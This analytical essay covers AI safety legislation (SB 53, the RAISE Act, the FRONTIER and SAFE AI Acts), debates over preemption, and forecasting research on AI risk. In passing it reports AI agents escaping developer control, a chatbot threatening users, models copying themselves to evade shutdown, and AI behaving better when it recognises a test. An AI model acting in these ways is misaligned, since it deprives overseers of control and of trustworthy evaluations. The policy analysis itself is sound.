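Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, with Anthropic's support and despite opposition from several technology trade groups. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must also report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no shutdown requirement and no outside audits, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

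If AI progress is slow, SB 53 probably provides most of what SB 1047 would have, at a lower cost. If alignment is hard, the parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped matter much more, because they were the ones that could have made a company hold back a model it wanted to release. Even those parts might have failed, since a shutdown switch is little use against a system that has copied itself elsewhere, and a court might not have recognised an unreasonable risk in time. SB 53 partly addresses this scenario by requiring large developers to summarise for the state the risks they find in their internal use of models.

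New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a release ban like the one in SB 1047, and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Safety groups supported it and the technology industry lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. These removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The main duties now apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue.

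### Preemption as a price

Technology companies wanted Congress to override laws like these. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium offered almost nothing in return, which may be why so few senators defended it.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, championed the order, while state officials from both parties objected. An executive order can't displace a state law by itself, but it can make the law more expensive for the state to keep. In March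 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The industry argues for preemption partly on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

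State laws also change what accelerationists will accept from Congress. In the earlier example, suppose the states have reached a strictness of 5, which is 3 points from the accelerationists' ideal of 2, and following one federal law instead of several state laws is worth 2 points to them. They will then accept a federal law as strict as 7 if it preempts the state laws. That law is 5 points from their ideal, but the 2-point gain leaves them no worse off than they are under the state laws.

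Safety advocates, whose ideal is 9, should also prefer a federal 7 to the states' 5. But if they expect that the states would otherwise reach 8 during the preemption period, they should refuse the deal. Two safety advocates with the same values can therefore disagree about the deal because they forecast state politics differently.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bargain like this on 4 June 2026. Their draft Great American AI Act would have given CAISI, the federal testing body, $100 million a year. CAISI would have licensed "independent verification organizations", and frontier developers would have had to hire one for regular audits. The auditors would have assessed whether a developer's safety measures were adequate, as well as whether it followed its own framework. The draft did not require developers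 to follow the auditors' recommendations, but one of Trahan's aides told Transformer that the final bill would.

In exchange, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called this a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but also opposed the preemption. The policy analyst Anton Leicht supported the trade because he thought the country urgently needed to start building federal capacity. House leaders of both parties were unenthusiastic about the bill, and some senior Republicans thought the preemption was too narrow.

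The draft would have given safety advocates stronger audits, but some of the losses would have fallen on AI ethics advocates. Roll Call reports that the draft would have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. AI ethics advocates value that kind of disclosure, and audits for catastrophic risk would not replace it.

This helps explain why the package did not win general agreement. By mid-June, groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A package can escape Underdal's law by trading gains, but only if it offers something to everyone who could block it.

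### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised and shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes different duties for companies of different sizes. All of the companies covered have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations:

- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report on each new model.
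- A "large" developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor each year to check that it does. It has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years.
- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also have a licensed organisation continually assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

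The bill narrowed some duties, applying the assessment of adequacy only to very large developers, and broadened others. The draft had counted a developer as large only if its revenue exceeded $500 million, which would have excluded a laboratory that spent billions on AI and earned $100 million. The new test would cover that laboratory but still exclude one that spent as much and sold almost nothing.

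Enforcement became stronger in one respect. The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Fines for defying an order could reach $10 million a day. These powers suit an obvious emergency better than they suit hard alignment, because a dangerous system may look safe for months, and it may be impossible to show that disaster is imminent until it is already close.

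The bill would also have made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds. That is a concession to people who fear informal licensing, after the government restricted Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June.

The standard for the assessments requires enough risk reduction for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an assessor that expects AI to cure most diseases could accept a large risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no duty to follow the assessor's recommendations, though an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

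The clearest loss was the draft's industry-wide protection for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the revision, notes that employees could still report a danger to the government but would have no protection if they were fired for it. The loss matters most when companies use powerful models internally, because employees may be the only people who can see a problem. Some state protections might have survived, since the preemption clause covered catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting but did not mention whistleblowers.

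That clause was narrower than the one in the draft, but it was still aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *What They're Saying*, published by Trahan's office, collected praise from nine organisations, including the youth-led safety group Encode and the Foundation for American Innovation, which liked the bill's "light-touch" approach. Several still had reservations. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and the lack of whistleblower provisions.

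The supporters that Trahan's office called "a broad coalition" did not span all four camps. The list included no trade association and no organisation known mainly for AI ethics.

### Preemption without the ceiling

Over the summer, AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents. OpenAI then asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That concession therefore remained even as the goal became more ambitious.

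On 16 September, a coalition including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies sent senators a letter (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal "floor" that states could exceed. These groups have quite different concerns, but they agreed on demands that would cost the industry a good deal. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement on a cheap measure would be, although nobody opposed to regulation signed.

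On 19 November, Trahan released a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act that made its preemption a floor, so stronger state laws would survive. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, also wanted to leave room for her state's own safeguards. Support for state laws can therefore come from a belief in states' authority as well as from fear of AI.

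By 4 December the SAFE AI Act had become a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranked it the strongest of three serious federal bills. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set binding safety standards and let the commerce secretary block releases. CAISI could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. The other two are the revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a release. None of the three would displace stronger state laws.

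Congress has passed none of them. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control the House, but a bill will still need to pass the Senate and will probably need President Trump's signature. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte in early December, but he had not formally joined the revised bill. Removing the preemption made the FRONTIER Act more acceptable to safety groups, but it also took away what CCIA most wanted from a federal law, and Trahan may have lost her main Republican partner because of it.

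Most of the SAFE AI Act, the strongest bill, would take effect only after 18 months, although its emergency orders would be available almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the delayed parts would start in July 2028. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The delay would do little harm if progress is slow, and would give the government time to hire competent evaluators, but if the forecasters are right, it would remove much of the bill's value in the scenario where the bill is most needed.

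### Whether a weak law is a first step

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a law shouldn't be judged by what it lost if it makes a stronger law easier to pass. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be the last. They argue that it gives policymakers evidence about AI's risks, which should help them avoid acting too early on bad assumptions or waiting too long. They also credit it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

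The history of audits gives this argument some support:

| Text | Who checks the developer | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Outside auditor | Compliance with the bill |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | No outside auditor | – |
| Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026 | Outside auditor | Whether the developer follows its own framework |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Licensed auditor | Also whether its safety measures are adequate |
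| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Outside auditor, plus a licensed assessor for the largest developers | Compliance, plus adequacy for the largest |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Models, against government standards |

Audit requirements grew stronger between 2025 and 2026. But part of that growth restored what SB 1047 had proposed, and the last three rows list bills, not laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws the three states have enacted as mainly concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

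It is also hard to know how much SB 53 caused. The obvious other explanation is the summer's incidents, and both the coalition letter and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors cited recent incidents. The summer's incidents can't explain everything, because Illinois had passed its audit requirement by early June. The Great American AI Act also had a transparency framework similar to California's and New York's, which suggests that the state laws gave Congress something to build on.

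A weak law can give other governments a model to build on, but New York is evidence that it can also give a reluctant governor an acceptable standard to settle for. The state's legislature had passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53, and Governor Hochul's amendments then weakened it to roughly the level of California's law.

The first-step argument is much less convincing when the weak law preempts state law. SB 53 left Illinois free to add audits. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties of that kind, so every later improvement would have required an act of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, made a similar objection to a federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October. He considered the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it would prevent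 stronger regulation.

A weak law could also use up the attention that might have produced a better one, even without preemption. But if progress is fast, a modest testing body in 2027 may be worth more than an excellent one in 2030. Supporters of a first step should therefore be able to say who could take the next one and why it would come in time.

### Two summit declarations

International declarations on AI look like an ideal case for Underdal's law, because governments can simply refuse to sign. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, signed a non-binding declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About 60 countries signed another non-binding statement at the Paris summit in February 2025.

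| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the danger | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No mention of catastrophe |
| Control | Risks from problems of control and alignment with human intent | No comparable passage |
| Developers | A particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing | Notes the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits |
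| Next steps on safety | Better testing tools, evaluation metrics and public expertise | More work on transparency and threats to reliable information |
| Other aims | Inclusive AI and help for developing countries | Wider access, good jobs, lower energy use and less market concentration |

The Paris text is plainly weaker on catastrophic risk. A government that cared mainly about losing control of AI would find little in it to cite. But it gives more attention to workers, the environment and the power of large companies, so an ethics advocate might reasonably prefer it.

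Even with the weaker safety language, the United States and Britain refused to sign. In his Paris speech, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement did not cover national security enough and lacked practical clarity on global governance. Because these objections differed, one more concession could not easily have satisfied both governments.

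The French hosts' priorities explain the Paris text better than Underdal's law does. The hosts changed the subject of the agreement as well as its strength, and countries that had accepted the old subject objected to the new one. The law better fits the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where the United States, Britain and China all endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary cooperation and required nothing of them.

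## Policies that reveal which scenario holds

Opponents in the AI debate agree more often on finding out what AI systems can do than on any other goal. This goal is also the strongest candidate for being both robust across scenarios and acceptable to opposing camps. A government that learns which scenario it is in can adapt its later choices accordingly. A camp that believes its own forecast should expect the evidence to support that forecast, so it has little reason to object.

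### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after learning something instead of before. If P(s) is the probability of scenario s, and u(p, s) and best(s) have the same meanings as in the earlier worked example, the value of learning for certain which scenario holds is:

value of information = [the sum, over all s, of P(s) × best(s)] − [the highest, over all p, of the sum over s of P(s) × u(p, s)]

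Suppose an official gives slow progress a probability of 0.6 and each of the two fast scenarios 0.2. The transparency law then has an expected payoff of 1.4, and so does the package of verification research and secure data centres. Licensing and the statement of principles do worse, so the best choice made blind is worth 1.4. An official who knew the scenario first would choose the transparency law if progress were slow, licensing if alignment were hard and the verification package under hostile rivalry:

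0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4

The information is therefore worth 2.0, more than the official could expect from any policy chosen without it. Most of that value comes from learning how fast progress will be. An official who learned only that progress would be fast would choose the verification package and could expect 3.2 overall, so also learning which fast scenario holds adds only 0.2.

But if the legislature would never pass any policy except the transparency law, the official gets 1.4 with or without the information, so the information is worth nothing. A testing body's reports are also worth nothing if nobody would do anything differently after reading them.

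The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces earlier versions of the argument, including one that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published in 1931. The argument is that someone who has seen a test result can still make the choice they would have made without it, so they can't expect to do worse. They expect to do better if some possible result would change their choice.

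The proof rests on assumptions that often fail in politics. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the test must not alter the thing it tests. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it still works by lighting it, which uses it up. The decision-maker must also know that they will learn correctly from the result and then choose the best option. In AI policy, the people who learn something are often not the people who choose.

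The table below uses each camp's probabilities from earlier. The last column is for an imperfect test, which indicates only whether progress will be slow or fast and is right 80 per cent of the time in either case. Each figure assumes that the camp itself would choose the policy afterwards.

| Who is choosing | Value of perfect information | Value of the 80 per cent test |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided official | 2.0 | 1.08 |
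| Accelerationists | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ethics advocates | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Hawks | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Safety advocates | 1.2 | 0 |

The test leaves no camp worse off, as Good's theorem requires. But accelerationists and safety advocates gain nothing from it, because neither result would change their minds about what to do. The test is worth far more to an undecided official than to any of the camps.

Accelerationists could even be worse off with the test if someone else acts on the result. Suppose the government would keep the transparency law after a "slow" result but switch to licensing after a "fast" one. Accelerationists think most "fast" results would be false alarms. Their expected payoff falls from 1.85 without the test to 1.01 with it, so they could reasonably oppose even a free test that was usually right. Dean Ball's worry that the June 2026 order was building the infrastructure for licensing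 is an example of this concern.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 other researchers argued that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence about the risk. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can make the evidence harder to get.

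One of their reasons is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also study the effects that are easiest to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect some risks for reasons unrelated to how serious they are.

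Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a compulsory nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

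They list 15 goals of this kind, including a public institute to study AI risks, registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had adopted only the institute. American states have since passed their own reporting requirements.

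Bommasani and a larger group that included Narayanan returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025. By then much of the disagreement had gone. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and they wanted governments to help produce evidence faster instead of waiting for it. They recommended incentives for testing models before release, compulsory disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. Most of these measures are also on Casper and colleagues' list.

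Bommasani's group warned against relying too heavily on computing power or cost to decide which developers a rule covers. Casper and colleagues accept that these are poor measures of risk but think they are good enough for process rules, since a mistake would at worst make a company do some unnecessary paperwork. That seems too optimistic, because the information can also cause problems of its own. They answer the objection that process rules could lead to overreach by saying that any later regulation would come from evidence that persuaded policymakers. This won't reassure an accelerationist who expects policymakers to misread the evidence.

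Deciding what to do about substantive rules in the meantime is harder. In the worked example, the official might do nothing until perfect information arrives, losing part of the benefit in the fast scenarios but none if progress is slow. Waiting is then better than choosing without the information as long as at least 9 per cent of the benefit in the fast scenarios remains. If the official is waiting for the 80 per cent test instead, at least 34 per cent must remain. A delay can therefore be worthwhile even when it loses much of the benefit in the fast scenarios, but it is much less worthwhile when the evidence will be unreliable. Asking for more evidence is reasonable if the person asking can say what evidence would arrive, when, and what it would change.

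### Whether evidence would settle the argument

If information resolved the camps' dispute about AI's future, governments could collect it before debating policy. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make and revise predictions, has tested how far this approach might work.

In April and May 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, and two subject experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks they read, debated online and held video calls in pairs, in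 which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Several of those who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the growing interest of governments and the public, not to anything a sceptic had told them. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. In an earlier FRI tournament, four months of discussion, with incentives to be persuasive, also did not materially move either specialists or generalists (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

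The more useful part of the 2023 study was a search for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. For the best of these, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated what participants' risk estimates would be if it didn't. The table gives some of the medians.

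| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: sceptics | Chance of it: concerned | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32.4% |
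| Major powers go to war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 40% / 18.9% |
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 20% / 23.8% |
| The US government requires testing before release | 10% | 80% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 21% / 21% |

The first of these would be expected to bring the two sides closest together, but for the median pair of opponents it would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-percentage-point gap, or about 5 per cent. Most of that would come from the concerned participant worrying a little less if evaluators found no dangerous abilities by 2030. If evaluators did find them, this pair would end up further apart, because the concerned participant's estimate would rise by much more than the sceptic's.

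Sceptics expected to move so little partly because their estimates were already low. To be consistent, a person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, so somebody who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent can't expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it at 1 per cent or higher. Sceptics can still be open to evidence. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold on the evaluators' finding, but thought that finding very unlikely.

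Concerned participants would learn most from alignment researchers changing their minds, while sceptics would learn most from superforecasters changing theirs. News that alignment researchers had become less worried would narrow the gap between the groups, because concerned participants would lower their estimates a great deal and sceptics would not change theirs. But both groups thought such news unlikely, and the concerned group would become more worried if it had not come by 2030. On balance, the question about alignment researchers was therefore expected to widen the gap.

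The mathematics row shows that a surprising event may do little to settle the disagreement between the two groups. Neither group thought the event in this row was likely by 2030, but AI systems solved famous open problems in 2026, which should satisfy any reasonable version of the question. According to the groups' 2023 forecasts, this would barely change the sceptics' estimate and would make the concerned group slightly less worried.

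FRI's second study tested whether better questions would help. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions and had eight forecasters, nearly all of them superforecasters, rate how informative each would be. The questions that resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The most informative question still provided only about 6 per cent of the information that the forecasters would get from knowing whether AI causes human extinction by 2100.

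That question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. The runner-up was whether AI systems would take away people's ordinary freedoms, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for more than a year. The experts gave more weight to whether researchers had succeeded in aligning advanced AI, while superforecasters gave more weight to concrete harms. With so few participants, the difference between the groups is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the first study. Some of the evidence that sceptics would find most persuasive is a disaster, so it may come too late.

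Other fields have had somewhat more success. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. About 34 per cent described a change of belief on one side or the other, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a new study on the point in dispute, which isn't possible when the dispute is about the year 2100.

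Information can still be useful for policy, because FRI's figures measure how much people's beliefs would change, whereas Good's theorem concerns their choices. In the worked example, the official switches from the verification package to the transparency law when the chance of slow progress passes 60 per cent. Evidence that moved the official from 59 to 61 per cent would change the decision, but evidence that moved an accelerationist from 99 to 80 per cent would not. People can also agree on what to do when their estimates differ widely. One of Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics thought that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance.

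### One question and two measurements

In November 2026, researchers tried to learn whether AI was about to take over AI research, one of the most important signals in the debate. The AI Futures Project's forecasters relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, while Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan cited expert reviewers' rejection of AI agents' research papers.

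Each side could accept the other's data and still keep its opinion. Even if METR guessed AI's share of the speed-up correctly, its range means AI could have added anywhere from about a quarter of the old rate of progress to more than one and a half times that rate. Someone who expects bottlenecks to hold can start from the lower end and still be consistent with the measurement.

People can also disagree about what a doubling means, even if they fully trust the measurement. Suppose two analysts both start with a 20 per cent belief that AI will automate AI research within two years. One thinks a doubling is four times as likely if that is true as if it is false, so this analyst's belief rises to 50 per cent. The other thinks good coding tools could well double the pace anyway and puts the ratio at 4 to 3, so this analyst's belief rises only to 25 per cent. They agreed before the measurement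 and now differ by 25 percentage points.

The concerned participants in FRI's study disagreed among themselves in a similar way. Some said a finding of dangerous abilities by 2030 would worry them more because powerful AI would be arriving sooner. Others said it would reassure them because it would mean somebody was running tests good enough to catch the problem.

The two analysts could have limited their disagreement by writing down their ratios before the measurement came out. A government could do the same by asking each camp in advance what it would conclude from each possible result.

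### When information can guide policy

A policy that produces information can help a government choose only if the information differs between scenarios, arrives in time, is hard to game, and reaches someone who can act on it. The table applies these four conditions to four sources of information. The entries are judgements, and a well-designed policy could improve some of them.

| Source | Differs between scenarios | Arrives in time | Hard to game | Someone can act on it |
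|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of models before release | For abilities, but less for alignment | Not if the company already uses the model internally | Only if outsiders choose the tests | Only if a bad result can delay the release |
| Incident reports | Weakly, since all scenarios have accidents | Usually for small failures | Only with penalties and whistleblowers | Yes, for faults that recur |
| Measurements of AI's effect on AI research | Strongly for speed, not for alignment | Perhaps by months | Not while companies supply the data | Unclear |
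| A disaster | Strongly | No | Yes | Yes, with fewer options left |

A signal that would look the same in every scenario has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't help show which scenario holds, however accurate it is. The number of people using AI, for example, could grow quickly whether or not alignment is hard. Evaluations test different things, and one that tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack won't show whether the model would resist its developer's control.

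How quickly information must arrive depends on the scenario it is meant to detect. Annual reports would be quick enough if AI changed the economy over decades. If a company could automate its research within months, annual reports might be out of date by the time they were published. Information is most valuable in these fast scenarios, where there is the least time to gather it.

Companies have reasons to make a signal look good or to avoid producing it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms about engineers who mention possible design faults in emails, which an opposing lawyer could later show to a jury. A duty to report known dangers could therefore discourage companies from looking for them. Casper and colleagues propose requiring the documentation and letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its peers, so that a suspiciously thin file would count against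 the developer. None of the seven governments they examined had adopted this rule. An AI system may also distort the signal if it can recognise a test and behave better during it.

Agreements among the camps leave out the last condition most often. Everyone can accept a test while disagreeing about what should follow from a bad result, and the government may then face a new political fight just when it needs to move quickly. Bommasani's group suggested "if-then" protocols, which set the response to particular evidence in advance. A safety advocate who expects a dangerous result next year could accept a rule that restricts a model only after such a result. An accelerationist who never expects one could accept it too, because they should expect the rule to impose almost no burden.

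This seems to be the best way to turn agreement about information into agreement about policy. It works less well if one side distrusts the test, as the false alarms in the earlier example show. The parties would therefore have to agree on the test's design and the standard of proof as well as the response.

### What information can cost

Besides the money, the most obvious drawback is false reassurance. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions. Those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Yet a shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on every launch would get through nine launches safely about 39 per cent of the time. The nine successes were therefore weaker evidence that the risk was acceptable than that it was not very high.

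Tests of AI models can mislead officials in the same way. When the 80 per cent test in the worked example returns "slow", there is still about a 14 per cent chance that progress will be fast. Good's theorem assumes that the official will take that 14 per cent into account. If a minister instead announces that a model has "passed" and cancels funding for secure data centres, the country may be worse off than if nobody had run the test. A testing body can reduce this danger by reporting what it didn't test and how often its methods would have missed a problem.

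Publishing a finding can also speed up a race. If the American government published strong evidence that AI was about to automate AI research, Chinese leaders might spend more on AI and American companies might take fewer precautions. Publication would then have changed the conditions that the test measured. In the worked example, perfect information is worth 2.0 points, and the two fast scenarios have a combined probability of 0.4. If publishing the answer lowered the payoff by 5 points in each of them, the expected loss would also be 2.0, cancelling the whole gain.

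Officials could keep such a finding secret, as national-security hawks would probably prefer. But secrecy would prevent outside researchers from catching mistakes, and ethics and safety advocates would have to trust an agency they couldn't check. A government could instead publish a model's failures and the safeguards it needs while withholding details that would help a rival build it. That wouldn't help if the dangerous fact is that rapid progress is possible, because a single sentence would reveal it.

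## Goals that hold up across scenarios but have no champion

Some goals may perform well in many futures even though no camp spends money, votes or bargaining power on them. In the worked example, the package of verification research and secure data centres was close to this position, and one confident camp's objection was enough to block it.

### Muehlhauser's doubt

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, explained why it was hard to give the money away. Few people shared the foundation's concern for the very long-term future, and nobody knew which "intermediate goals" would clearly improve the outcome. After hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field, he found "very little consensus" about which would do more good than harm, or even about whether faster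 or slower AI progress would be safer.

These people mostly had similar values, so their difficulty was sign uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a policy helps or harms overall. Muehlhauser made a few exceptions, including some lines of alignment research and wider awareness of how hard it is to be sure that a complex AI system is safe. He advised many others to build skills and credibility for a later "AI crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions.

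One commenter replied that hardly anybody had tried to find such goals. The commenter had seen very few of the candidate lists, scenario exercises and comparisons of options that a serious attempt should have produced. If the commenter was right, later lists could be real progress, but if the problem itself is very hard, as Muehlhauser said, anyone offering a confident list needs stronger evidence for it.

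### Four plans for advanced AI

Late in 2025 the AI Futures Project published such a list, a guest post by Nick Marsh, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Marsh agrees that most proposals look confusing once somebody traces their effects step by step. He is more confident about two priorities for the US government, which are to understand what AI companies are doing and to prepare to coordinate with rivals. He judges policies against four plans:

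- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow AI development and can check each other's compliance.
- Plan B: the US government takes charge without a strong agreement, builds a lead of at least a year and spends it on automated alignment research.
- Plan C: companies race with little government involvement, but the leaders are somewhat concerned about alignment and hope to buy time for it.
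- Plan D: companies race and the leader isn't concerned.

Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the safest but also the least likely, while C and D are the most likely. He therefore looks for policies that make A or B more likely and do little damage if C or D happens instead.

This is a narrower test than scenario robustness. The plans describe what governments and companies choose to do as well as how the technology turns out, and all four assume superintelligence is a realistic prospect. None of them covers slow progress, so his recommendations need to be checked separately against that scenario.

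### A registry, a retrofit and a committee

Marsh's chip registry would be a database of powerful AI chips, with the owner and location of each. Two governments that agreed to limit the training of new models would each worry that the other had hidden chips. The United States could start alone, because large data centres give off so much heat that intelligence agencies should be able to find most of them. Officials could probably demand the information within the country under the Defense Production Act. Waiting makes the job harder, since the number of chips keeps growing and China is learning to make its own.

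Governments would also worry about the chips they knew of. Marsh proposes a kit that would let a data centre run models from an approved list but not train new ones. Companies could then keep selling their existing services under an agreement, so they should oppose it less than if they had to unplug their machines. He wants public money for research and for trials in small data centres. A full programme would need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

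His third proposal is a small joint committee of Congress, set up for two years to investigate how AI companies work and how the country should prepare for very fast progress. It would have its own staff and could issue subpoenas and hear classified evidence.

If progress is slow, all three would waste some money and attention but probably do little other harm. In a hostile rivalry, an adversary that stole the registry would have a list of targets for sabotage. The retrofit is more worrying if a government or company tries to seize power, because whoever controlled the approved list could decide which AI everyone else was allowed to run. The retrofit might also fail if alignment is hard, since a dangerous model could already be on the list.

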